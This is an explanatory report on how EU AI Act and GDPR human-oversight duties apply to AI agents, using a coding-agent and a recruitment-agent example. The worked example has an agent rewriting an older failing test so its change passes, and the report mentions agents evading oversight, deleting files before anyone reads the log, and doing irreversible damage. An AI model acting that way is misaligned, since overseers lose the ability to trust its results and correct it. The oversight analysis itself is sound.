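# Legal Human-Oversight Requirements and the Actual Review of AI Agents' Work

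## AI agents, approval points and human oversight

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people monitor an AI system, check its output and step in if something is wrong. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for uses the Act classifies as high-risk, and data protection law and some sector rules contain related duties. Lawmakers usually have in mind a system that produces one output at a time, such as a credit score or a reading of a scan, and a person who looks at that output before anyone acts on it.

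Legal human-oversight requirements fit AI agents poorly. An AI agent is an AI system that completes a task by planning and taking actions through tools, such as running code or sending messages. It can take dozens of actions during a task, while the person who assigned it may see only an occasional request for permission and then the finished work. That person's control depends on when they can intervene, and on what they can see and change at that point.

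### From instruction to pull request

There is no generally agreed definition of an AI agent. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a usage study by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it act. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) describes a loop in which the model plans a step, acts, observes the result, adjusts and repeats until it finishes or needs something from a person. Each action it takes through a tool is a tool call. Besides the model, an agent has a harness (the instructions and guardrails under which the model operates), tools, and an environment, which determines the files and systems the agent can access. Users can change much of the harness, tools and environment without changing the model, and much of the practical control over agents works this way.

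Suppose an online shop's checkout page accepts expired discount codes. A developer describes the fault in an issue, which is an entry in the project's list of things to fix, and assigns it to Copilot cloud agent, a product of the code-hosting company GitHub. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* and GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describe what happens next. The agent creates a branch, a separate line of the code where changes don't affect the main version, and opens a draft pull request. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that someone must accept before they become part of the project.

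The agent then works in the background, in its own temporary computing environment. It finds where the checkout page handles discount codes, adds a comparison with today's date and runs the project's automated tests. An older test now fails because it relied on a discount code from last year, so the agent rewrites that test. It saves its changes to the branch as it works. It has up to 59 minutes to finish, after which it posts a notice and requests the developer's review. The developer reads the changes and accepts them, asks for more work or rejects them.

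### Five points at which a person can act

That developer acted twice, at the start and at the end. Other products, and other settings of the same product, give a person more chances to act. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) sorts software developers' oversight work into four forms: control beforehand, joint planning, live monitoring and review afterwards. This report counts permission prompts as a separate, fifth point because the agent stops and waits for the answer.

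Before a task begins, a person can limit an agent by choosing which tools it has and which folders it can reach, writing standing instructions, and listing actions it must never take. A model may fail to follow a written instruction to leave the payment code alone, but a deny rule in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, blocks the action in every mode, even the one that skips almost all other checks. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* treats setting limits in advance as a form of oversight, because live intervention can only do so much with agents. The weakness of this approach is that someone has to foresee the problem.

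*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues that people still influence an AI agent by shaping the conditions under which it acts.

The next approval point is plan approval, where a person accepts or rejects the agent's proposed plan before work starts. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads the code and drafts a plan without changing the source files. The user can then approve the plan and let the agent run, approve it but review each edit, or send the agent back to planning. xAI's *Plan Mode* describes a similar feature. For the discount codes, a plan might propose an expiry check on the checkout page, and the developer might reply that the check belongs on the shop's server. The plan would not mention the old test, because the agent ran into that problem only later. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the general point that a user who approves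 a high-level plan cannot catch an error in the details of a single action.

While working, an agent may show permission prompts, which ask a person to approve an action before the agent takes it. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists the typical occasions as running a command, modifying a file and reaching an outside resource. The main strength of a prompt is that the agent does not take the action until the person answers. Current versions of Claude Code, however, start with an automated reviewer in place of the prompt, a second model that checks the agent's actions. The weakness of a prompt, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out, is that it usually shows a command but not its effect on the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but a person who approves it authorises whatever code the script contains.

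A person can also follow the agent's log or visible reasoning, interrupt it when it goes off course, and correct it or start again. This requires someone to be watching, and because the agent doesn't wait for them, it may delete a file before they read the log entry about it. Sometimes the agent stops on its own to ask a question, which gives the person a chance to intervene without having to look for one.

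The last approval point is final sign-off, when a person approves the finished work. For code, this usually means accepting the pull request. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* advises checking the work thoroughly first. It also explains that in projects that require approvals, the approval of the developer who requested the agent's work does not count, so another reviewer must approve it.

Final sign-off is a kind of retrospective review, which means checking an action or output after the agent has taken or produced it. What the review can still prevent depends on the task. The discount-code fix stays on its branch until someone accepts it, so rejecting it keeps it out of the shop. But an agent that answers customers' emails or pays invoices has already done so by the time anyone reads its report, so rejecting its work can only lead to a correction afterwards.

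### Approving each step or watching the whole

Writers on AI policy usually describe a person's position by its relation to a "loop". In 2019 a European Commission expert group defined human-in-the-loop as the "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle of the system" (quoted in Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*), but added that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable. A person on the loop monitors the system, which keeps running unless they intervene.

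Some of the confusion around the phrase "human in the loop" comes from its mixed origins. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), it combines three traditions. In aviation, the person must prevent unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, the person must authorise consequential actions; and in machine learning, people's responses help to train the model. Someone who clicks "approve" on an agent's command may be doing all three.

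Kevin Baum and Johann Laux distinguish more sharply between a person in the loop and a person on the loop. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) adopts their taxonomy. A person in the loop must contribute before the process can produce an output. A person on the loop stands outside the normal process and can prevent, change or override its output. In this taxonomy, only the person on the loop exercises oversight. A person who must approve every output is in the loop, and provides no oversight if they approve as a matter of routine.

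This conflicts with the common view that approving each step is the strictest control. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the strongest and slowest form of control, and adds that it degrades into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. The disagreement is partly about terminology. On either view, approval protects people only as long as the approver judges each case and is prepared to refuse.

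Products mix the roles of approver and observer. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) describes the user of a highly autonomous agent as an "approver", whom the agent consults when it fails, reaches a high-risk state or needs consent for a consequential action. One level higher, the user is an "observer", who can read activity logs and use an emergency off switch. Even the approver leaves most steps unexamined.

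Longer tasks push people from the first position towards the second. Ten prompts are easy to read, but three hundred at twenty seconds each take a hundred minutes, and the person has to stay at the screen throughout, which removes much of the reason for delegating the task. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* notes that a user who is asked about every file change and command cannot start a large task and walk away. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assumes that people cannot approve each action in long chains, and recommends human decisions at defined points, chosen according to the risk of an action and whether anyone can reverse it.

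Limits and plans set at the start can replace some of the lost checking. But they cover only what people can foresee, and a longer task leaves more room for surprises like the old test. The person who reviews the result has to deal with anything that nobody foresaw or saw happen. That person makes a single decision about everything the agent did, often knowing less about the individual steps than someone who had followed along.

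### Effective and nominal oversight

Oversight is effective when the person overseeing the system can understand it, notice a problem and change the outcome in time. A person who holds the title or gives the approval but has no real influence on the outcome provides only nominal oversight.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, break the first idea into four conditions, and a person must meet all of them. The discount-code review shows what each involves:

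- Causal power: the developer can reject the change, and the rejection holds. A stop button that does not work is a "pseudo-option", and a mere observer has no causal power at all.
- Epistemic access, or sufficient knowledge: the developer can find out that the agent rewrote an old test, and knows enough about the checkout code to tell whether the rewrite was legitimate.
- Self-control: the developer is free to decide and able to keep their attention on the work. A job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders does not meet this condition.
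- Fitting intentions: the developer wants to find faults, and is not just trying to clear a queue of requests.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, instead measure the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood or severity of harm. The two approaches can lead to different judgements, because a capable, attentive reviewer may still miss a fault and a careless one may be lucky. The four conditions have a practical advantage for a legal duty, because an organisation can check most of them before anything goes wrong, although intentions are hard to inspect.

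People can have formal authority to override a system but be unable to use it in practice, as an older system in Poland shows. From 2014 to 2019, the country's public employment services used an algorithm that sorted job seekers into three categories, which determined how much help they received. Advisers had the authority to override it. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU institutions' privacy watchdog, reports that they also had excessive workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to use that authority, and that some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Such arrangements can also do harm by creating what Gaube and colleagues call an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do it.

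Even a reviewer with time and authority can end up providing only nominal oversight. Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output instead of looking into the matter. A developer who sees a tidy description and passed tests may accept the discount-code fix without opening the test that the agent rewrote. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows many requests for approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) presents it as one side of a dilemma, since too many prompts lead users to click "approve" by reflex, while too few allow an agent to do irreversible damage.

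Automation bias and fatigue call for different remedies. Fatigue builds up with repetition, so fewer prompts should reduce it. Automation bias can affect even the first output a person sees, and there is no obvious reason why fewer prompts would make anyone more sceptical of the finished work.

### The legal duty and the approval button

An approval button in a product may not satisfy a legal requirement for human oversight. The button records who approved which action and when, but that record alone doesn't show whether the person read the change, understood it or was free to refuse. For example, a project's history contains the same entry whether the developer studied every changed line or only glanced at the test results.

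An agent that never asks for permission may still be under effective oversight if someone has set tight limits and a competent reviewer has the time and authority to reject the result. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* therefore recommends that evaluators measure whether people detect problems, how well they intervene and whether they can recover, not just whether an approval widget exists. It also says that, besides an approval button, a person needs a way to inspect the evidence, change or reject a plan, pause the work, withdraw the agent's access and restore a safe state.

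Some legal duties may be met if a person is able to intervene, while others require a person to make the decision. When agents work largely unwatched, the question is when approval at the end of the task meets such a duty and when it gives only the appearance of oversight.

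## What the EU AI Act requires of human oversight

The AI Act mainly requires that people be able to oversee a high-risk AI system and intervene. Article 14 requires people to confirm a result before anyone acts on it only when the system identifies people remotely from their biometric data. The provider, which develops the system and markets it or puts it into service, must build it to comply with Article 14. The deployer, which uses the system under its own authority, must follow Article 26 in running it.

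Neither article applies yet. An amendment in July 2026 postponed both until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Even then, they will probably not cover most coding agents.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

Suppose a company sells an agent that reads job applicants' CVs, looks up their published work, ranks them and emails the ones it turns down. The Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use, so the company would have to meet Article 14 as the agent's provider.

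Paragraph 1 of Article 14 requires the provider to design the system, including suitable interface tools, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, with amendments up to 27 July 2026). The paragraph does not define "effectively" or specify whether someone must follow the agent throughout or may wait until a task is over. Lawyers disagree about whether final sign-off can be enough.

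Under paragraph 2, the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The provider has to consider both the intended use and foreseeable misuse, such as a personnel department using the recruitment agent to decide which of its own staff to dismiss. The paragraph emphasises risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and robustness, so human review supplements testing and can't replace it.

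Paragraph 3 requires measures that match the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of its use. An agent that sends rejections by itself has more autonomy than one that hands a recruiter a ranked list, so it needs stronger measures. These don't have to involve more approvals, since holding outgoing emails until a recruiter has looked at them would protect candidates better than twenty permission prompts about opening files.

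Under the same paragraph, the provider can build a measure into the system where technically feasible, identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The hold on emails would be a measure of the first kind. An instruction that a recruiter must read every proposed rejection would be of the second kind, and its effect depends on what the deployer does.

Paragraph 4 is the most specific. The provider must supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it can do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate":

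- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance. The recruiter would need to know, for instance, that the agent reads scanned CVs badly.
- Remain aware of automation bias.
- Interpret the output correctly, with the help of whatever interpretation tools are available. A score of 80 might mean a strong candidate or only a CV that resembles earlier ones.
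- Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
- Intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These abilities cover much of what Sterz and colleagues' four conditions for effective oversight require. The power to override and to stop gives overseers causal power, and the duties on understanding and interpretation give them the knowledge they need. The list omits the fourth condition, that the overseer wants to find faults. The paragraph also covers only what people are able to do, so a provider could equip the recruiter with all five abilities and the recruiter might never use any of them.

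Some of the five requirements in paragraph 4 are hard to meet for agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a legal analysis of how the AI Act deals with agents, notes that the paragraph assumes people can understand an agent's behaviour in real time and can halt the agent and undo what it did. It argues that these assumptions may not hold. Agents may work faster than anyone can read and may pass work to other agents. An automatic shutdown requires someone to foresee the event that should trigger it, and a rollback requires a safe earlier state.

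The point about foreseeing events applies less to the stop button in paragraph 4, because a person can press it for a reason nobody thought of beforehand. But that person has to notice the problem first. If the recruitment agent has already emailed two hundred rejections, pressing the button only prevents further ones. The company can write to the rejected candidates again, but some of them may have taken other jobs by then.

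Gardhouse and colleagues also find the Act's disclosure duties for model developers too general to give agent providers the information they need. Many agents run on a general-purpose model that another company developed, and the agent's provider has to know a good deal about that model to explain the agent's limits to an overseer. The voluntary code of practice for model developers lists loss of control as a risk they must assess and a model's ability to evade oversight as a source of risk, but it offers little concrete guidance on how to keep an agent under control.

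Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers the double check disproportionate. The other paragraphs contain no such requirement, which suggests that Article 14 does not generally require approval of each result before use, although a particular system's risks may still call for it.

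### The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias

The second of the five abilities concerns automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. It names no other, although overseers are probably subject to several. The Commission's first draft of April 2021 already mentioned automation bias. The European Parliament had warned that people may come to trust AI more than their own judgement, and had called for safety by design and appropriate training to overcome the bias, but the final text requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of it.

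Their main doubt is about enforcement. To prove that automation bias affected a decision, an authority would have to know what an unbiased person would have decided, and for many decisions nobody can establish that. If a recruiter accepts the agent's ranking and a good candidate loses out, the recruiter may have relied on the ranking without thinking, or may have read the candidate's CV and agreed with the ranking. Both leave the same record, and there is seldom agreement on who the best candidate was.

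An authority could check fairly easily whether the provider had supplied a warning or a training module. This would make the duty enforceable, but in a weak form, since a reviewer who knows about automation bias may still give in to it. Experiments are needed to measure how often this happens.

The awareness duty binds providers, but Laux and Ruschemeier point out that automation bias arises at the deployer, where the overseers work, and that its causes include a person's motivation and the organisation around them as well as the system's design. A provider can change the screen on which the recruiter sees the ranking, but it cannot control a manager who expects three hundred decisions by Friday. The Act also does not treat a design that encourages over-reliance as a reason to classify a system as high-risk.

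Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards under the Act should refer to current research on automation bias and on how people work with AI. They also ask whether the law should regulate the risk of automation bias directly instead of relying on people's awareness of it. A direct rule could address workload and incentives, which an on-screen warning does not change.

### What Article 26 asks of the deployer

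The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers of high-risk systems to take appropriate technical and organisational measures to ensure they follow the provider's instructions for use. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

This second duty comes closest to addressing nominal oversight. In Poland's job centres, overworked and undertrained advisers had a mostly formal power to override the algorithm. Under the wording of Article 26, that arrangement would fail on training and arguably on authority. It might also fail on support, if support includes enough time. But the article doesn't mention time or workload, and a deployer could argue that support means a help desk and a manual.

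Deployers must also monitor the system's operation on the basis of the instructions. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk under Article 79, which includes risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider or distributor and the supervisory authority without undue delay, and suspend its use. After a serious incident, they must immediately notify the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Banks and other financial institutions meet the monitoring duty if they follow the internal governance rules of financial services law.

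The power to suspend an agent is important because a reviewer at the end of one task may see only that task. A recruiter may think little of the fourth strange rejection in a week, but a person who looks across all the agent's work could recognise a pattern and stop the system. For that to happen, someone at the deployer has to collect what individual reviewers notice.

Deployers must keep a high-risk system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, as far as the logs are under their control. The log may be the only way to find out later which pages an agent read about a candidate and in what order. But the article doesn't expressly require a reviewer to read the logs before approving the agent's work.

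The Act also requires that affected people be informed. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. A deployer whose system makes or assists decisions about people in the areas the Act lists must tell those people that it is in use. Job candidates who know that an agent ranked them can complain, and a complaint may reveal a fault that the recruiter missed.

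### Must deployers carry out the provider's measures?

Gardhouse and colleagues see a gap between Articles 14 and 26. The provider must build oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer. The deployer must follow the instructions for use, but in their view this general duty "does not clearly extend to establishing complex oversight mechanisms". They read the monitoring duty as passive observation, with suspension if a risk arises. They then go further and conclude that deployers are not required to implement the measures in practice. If they are right, the instruction that a recruiter must read every proposed rejection would be little more than advice.

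Article 26(1) doesn't support the stronger conclusion. It requires deployers to take measures to ensure that they use the system according to its instructions, and the wording is the same in the amended text of July 2026, as reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. Article 13 of the Act as adopted in 2024 requires the instructions to include the human oversight measures. So if the instructions say that a recruiter reads every proposed rejection, a company that lets the agent send rejections unread is not using the system as instructed.

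Two other provisions support this reading. Article 26(3) preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". This wording lets the deployer decide how to implement the measures, and it would be odd if the deployer could leave them out. Article 27 requires some deployers, including public bodies and companies that assess credit, to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first use. According to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*, this assessment must cover the oversight measures implemented in accordance with the instructions.

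But a smaller gap remains that matters for agents, because the deployer's duty is only as specific as the provider's instructions. If a provider writes only "ensure appropriate human review," a deployer who has someone click through a list of rejections could claim to have complied. Similarly, Gardhouse and colleagues accept that the monitoring duty in Article 26(5) might amount to real-time auditing, but only if the provider asks for it in the instructions.

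The provider may also lack the information to write good instructions. It doesn't know how many applications the company receives or how experienced its recruiters are, and if the system is an agent, it may not know which tools the company will connect. A cautious provider could respond with a long list of demanding checks, which would shift responsibility to the deployer on paper. Gardhouse and colleagues mention that US software companies have sometimes shifted risk management onto their users in this way.

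The Act also sets the standard of effective oversight in its article on design. Article 26 does not expressly require the deployer's oversight to be effective. It requires suitable people and adherence to the instructions, so an authority challenging a careless sign-off would have to argue from those requirements, for example that the reviewer lacked the necessary support or that the instructions called for a real examination. Both arguments seem possible, but they take more work than pointing to an express duty.

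### Which agents the rules cover

Articles 14 and 26 apply only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 6* defines two groups of these. The first is AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, covered by the EU product laws listed in the Act's Annex I, if an outside body must assess the product before sale. The second is AI for the uses listed in Annex III, which fall in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes.

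Most AI systems belong to neither group. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a Commission estimate that 5 to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

Software development is not one of the eight areas. The agent that repaired the online shop's discount codes would therefore not be high-risk, and Articles 14 and 26 would not apply to the developer's review of its pull request. The same should be true of most coding agents. This is an inference from the list, which the Commission regards as exhaustive. The Commission has not said this about coding agents in particular.

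Whether a system is high-risk depends on the purpose its provider intends, as described in the provider's instructions, advertising, sales material and technical documents. A coding agent doesn't become high-risk just because a bank uses it to write part of a credit-scoring program. The finished program would be high-risk if the bank used it to score individuals, and the duties would apply to that program.

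General-purpose agents are harder to classify. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, reports that organisations regularly ask whether tools such as Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT are high-risk, since people could use them for almost anything. The European Commission addressed this question in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit it or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Excluding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it.

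On that reading, whether a coding agent is exempt depends on how its maker describes it. A tool sold for writing and testing software stays outside the list. If the maker advertises the same tool as an assistant for any computer task and gives sorting job applications as an example, it could be a high-risk system even for customers who only write code with it. The final guidelines may well treat such cases differently.

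A deployer can also turn an agent into a high-risk system. A company that connects an ordinary coding agent to its recruitment inbox and has it rank applicants changes the agent's intended purpose. Article 25 then makes the company the provider, so it must itself meet Article 14. The original maker must cooperate, for example by describing the agent's known limitations and giving access for tests. But Gardhouse and colleagues note that the maker is exempt from these duties if it has clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for high-risk use, in which case the company would have a provider's obligations for a product it may barely understand.

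### Adding a human does not remove high-risk status

Under the European Commission's draft, a provider cannot avoid the high-risk rules by having a person approve everything the agent produces. Only the intended purpose decides whether a use is on the high-risk list, and the Commission states that human involvement "has no effect on the classification". The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so a provider cannot use that oversight to show that a system isn't high-risk.

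Article 6(3) exempts systems on the list that pose no significant risk of harm because they perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of a completed human activity, detect deviations from earlier decision patterns, or prepare for an assessment that someone else makes. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, but must document its reasons and register the system. Human involvement can be evidence that the system's task is a small one.

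The draft interprets these exemptions narrowly. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for would be exempt, since it does not evaluate anyone. A system that scores or ranks material for a human decision-maker generally performs more than a procedural task. In the Commission's view, a system that recommends an outcome in a particular case does more than prepare the decision, even though a person makes that decision. The recruitment agent also fails to qualify because it evaluates candidates' personal characteristics from their data. This is profiling, and a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk.

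One of these exemptions covers systems that compare completed human assessments with earlier ones and flag deviations. Nobody may change an assessment on that basis without "proper human review". In the draft, the European Commission takes this to mean a meaningful and comprehensive review that considers the system's result together with the material behind the original assessment. A reviewer who read only an agent's summary would not meet that description. The passage interprets Article 6 and does not bind anyone who applies Article 14, but it gives some idea of what the Commission means by review.

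Providers of agents can't avoid the rules by dividing the work either. The recruitment agent could, for example, consist of four smaller agents that convert CVs to text, collect information about candidates, rank them and write the emails. Taken alone, the agent that converts CVs performs a narrow procedural task and could be exempt. But the draft treats a combination of agents as a single system if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, and it expressly includes agents that work through linked actions. One part of such a system can keep its exemption only if it is genuinely separable and doesn't feed the decision.

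This principle suits agents well, because a group's effect on a person may not be visible in any one component. It also affects where oversight should take place. If the four agents form one system, Article 14 requires that people can effectively oversee the whole system, and a recruiter who only checks the wording of the final emails sees very little of it. However, linking agents does not by itself make them high-risk, so ten coding agents that repair a web shop together still serve none of the listed high-risk purposes.

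### Guidance and standards still to come

The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. They are also late, since Article 6 set a deadline of 2 February 2026. The consultation on them ran until 23 July 2026, and in September the European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* still described them as a draft. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a compliance company's guide, reports that the Commission intends to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, from the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, said there was no formal timetable, but it is probably the older account because it still gives the consultation's original closing date in June.

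Even the final version will only help companies determine whether their systems are high-risk. The Commission has promised separate guidelines on how to meet the requirements, but in July 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) still listed guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, on risk management and on quality management as future publications. Providers have had to work out from the wording of Article 14 how much oversight is enough for an autonomous agent.

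Technical standards should eventually fill in some of the detail. Under the Act, a system that conforms to a harmonised standard, one the EU requested and then published in its Official Journal, is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in May 2023 and that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026, when the others were still in development.

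One of the drafts, prEN 18229-3, lists retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. Retrospective review would include final sign-off. But a provider cannot tell from the list alone when retrospective review would be sufficient, or whether a high-risk agent would also need one of the others. A draft also does not carry the presumption of conformity.

Retrospective review comes too late to stop the recruitment agent's emails. An alert could stop an email before it goes out if the designers thought of the right warning sign. Continuous monitoring doesn't require them to predict warning signs, but it takes the most staff time.

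### When the duties begin

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets the start dates. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation is dated 8 July 2026, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) to the uses in Annex III, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) to AI in the regulated products of Annex I.

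The rules were delayed partly because the standards were missing. The Commission had proposed to tie the start date to when such supporting material was ready, but lawmakers chose fixed dates. The duties will therefore begin on those dates even if the standard on oversight is still a draft.

Article 111 gives a grace period to high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the 2026 regulation clarified the scope of this grace period. In the original version, the Act applies to such a system only once its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Providers of agents often replace the underlying model or add tools. How long an older recruitment agent may operate without the oversight Article 14 requires could depend on whether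 such an update counts as a significant design change.

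## Data protection law and meaningful human involvement

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions about people that a machine makes alone. It has applied since May 2018, while the AI Act's oversight duties are still to come. To avoid the restriction, a company has to show that a person really took part in the decision. Courts and regulators have examined several such claims, and their rulings give some idea of how they would treat a person's approval of an AI agent's work.

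Article 22 covers only decisions that have legal effects for an individual or affect them in a similarly significant way. It does not apply when a developer accepts a fix for an online shop's discount codes, because that decision is not about an individual. It can apply to an agent that ranks job applicants and emails the rejections, whether or not the AI Act classifies that agent as high-risk.

### What Article 22 prohibits

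Article 22(1) of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a significant decision "based solely on automated processing". Although this is worded as a right, a company has to comply even if nobody objects. The lawyer Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* describes the paragraph as a prohibition in principle, and the Court of Justice of the EU read it the same way in 2023.

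GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR Automated individual decision-making, including profiling* lists three exceptions. A decision may be fully automated if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the company must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision (Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making*). Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health data.

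Human review can therefore happen before or after a decision is made. If a recruiter properly considers each proposed rejection before it goes out, the decision falls outside Article 22. Reviewing a rejection only after the candidate complains is a safeguard for a decision that was already made automatically, so an employer that relies on complaints alone still needs one of the three exceptions.

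The GDPR does not define the word "solely" in Article 22. The EU's data protection regulators defined it in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which they revised in February 2018. Under the guidelines, a company cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and oversight of the decision must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. According to *Article 29 Working Party Releases Guidelines on Automated Individual Decision-Making and Profiling*, the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth's summary of the draft, this data includes anything the affected person has supplied. If an employee routinely applies machine-generated profiles to people without influencing the result, the decision still counts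 as solely automated.

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, explains this test in more detail in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft. The draft says reviewers need to be able to consider facts that the algorithm doesn't have. In one of its examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, but a human would see that the worker had a dentist's appointment. Reviewers also need a general understanding of how the algorithm reaches its results. The draft sets no minimum time per case, but it warns that involvement becomes less meaningful as reviewers have less time, for example under daily targets.

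According to the draft, human involvement is less meaningful if the reviewer only checks the algorithm's output, especially when nobody can tell how the algorithm produced it, because the decision has in effect already been made. But a thorough analysis can still be meaningful if it takes place before the final decision. Final sign-off can therefore count as meaningful human involvement, at least in the view of this regulator, whose guidance does not bind a court.

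Formal authority isn't enough either. The draft describes a manager who immediately sees that an alert concerns the wrong employee but has never been told how to make changes in the system. The EDPS's 2025 paper on human oversight reports the same problem on a larger scale among advisers in Poland's job centres. It also describes many common assumptions about how people monitor decision systems as too optimistic.

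### What Uber could not prove

The most instructive ruling on human reviewers concerns four Uber drivers, three in Britain and one in Portugal, whose accounts the company closed for alleged fraud. Uber said software only raised the first suspicion. It said a specialised team then investigated, using internal protocols and its own knowledge and experience, and could close an account only if two employees agreed. According to De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, the lower court accepted this explanation and found meaningful human intervention.

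On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. The protocols required employees to analyse facts beyond the software's findings, but BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports that Uber did not explain how the employees had influenced these decisions. The court also saw no evidence that Uber had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that the team was in Kraków and that the court heard no examples or numbers to support Uber's account. The court found that the reviews had not been shown to be much more than "a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Turner, 2023).

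The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed the driver before closing the account. Nobody disputed the interview, and the court considered it plausible that a person had really intervened. Article 22 doesn't generally require an interview, and an interviewer may have made up their mind beforehand. But an interview can give the reviewer information the software lacked, and the driver can confirm that it took place.

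Uber lost because it could not substantiate what the Kraków employees had done in the other three cases, although it had a written procedure and a two-person rule, which is more than a single approval button provides. The court did not establish that the employees had ignored these cases, and they may have studied them carefully. The lower court had accepted the description of their work, but the appeal court found it insufficient. This is one national court's assessment of the facts, but other companies would be unwise to rely on a procedure alone.

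Uber then failed to comply with the judgment in time. In October 2023 a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

The court also decided two related cases that day about drivers' access to information, one against Uber and one against Ola, another ride-hailing company. Ola's drivers wanted to know about their fraud probability scores, their earnings profiles and how the company allocated journeys. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands Uber Ola found to violate drivers rights*, the automated decisions in the three cases included assigning rides, calculating prices and fraud scores, rating drivers and closing accounts.

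The court gave the drivers most of the information they had asked for, but only because it considered these decisions solely automated. Metikoš (2023), in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, criticises this limit. In many cases a human formally makes the decision but an algorithm plays a crucial part, and the person affected has just as much interest in an explanation. Metikoš prefers the approach of the Austrian regulator, which in 2020 granted a request for information about a decision that was not fully automated.

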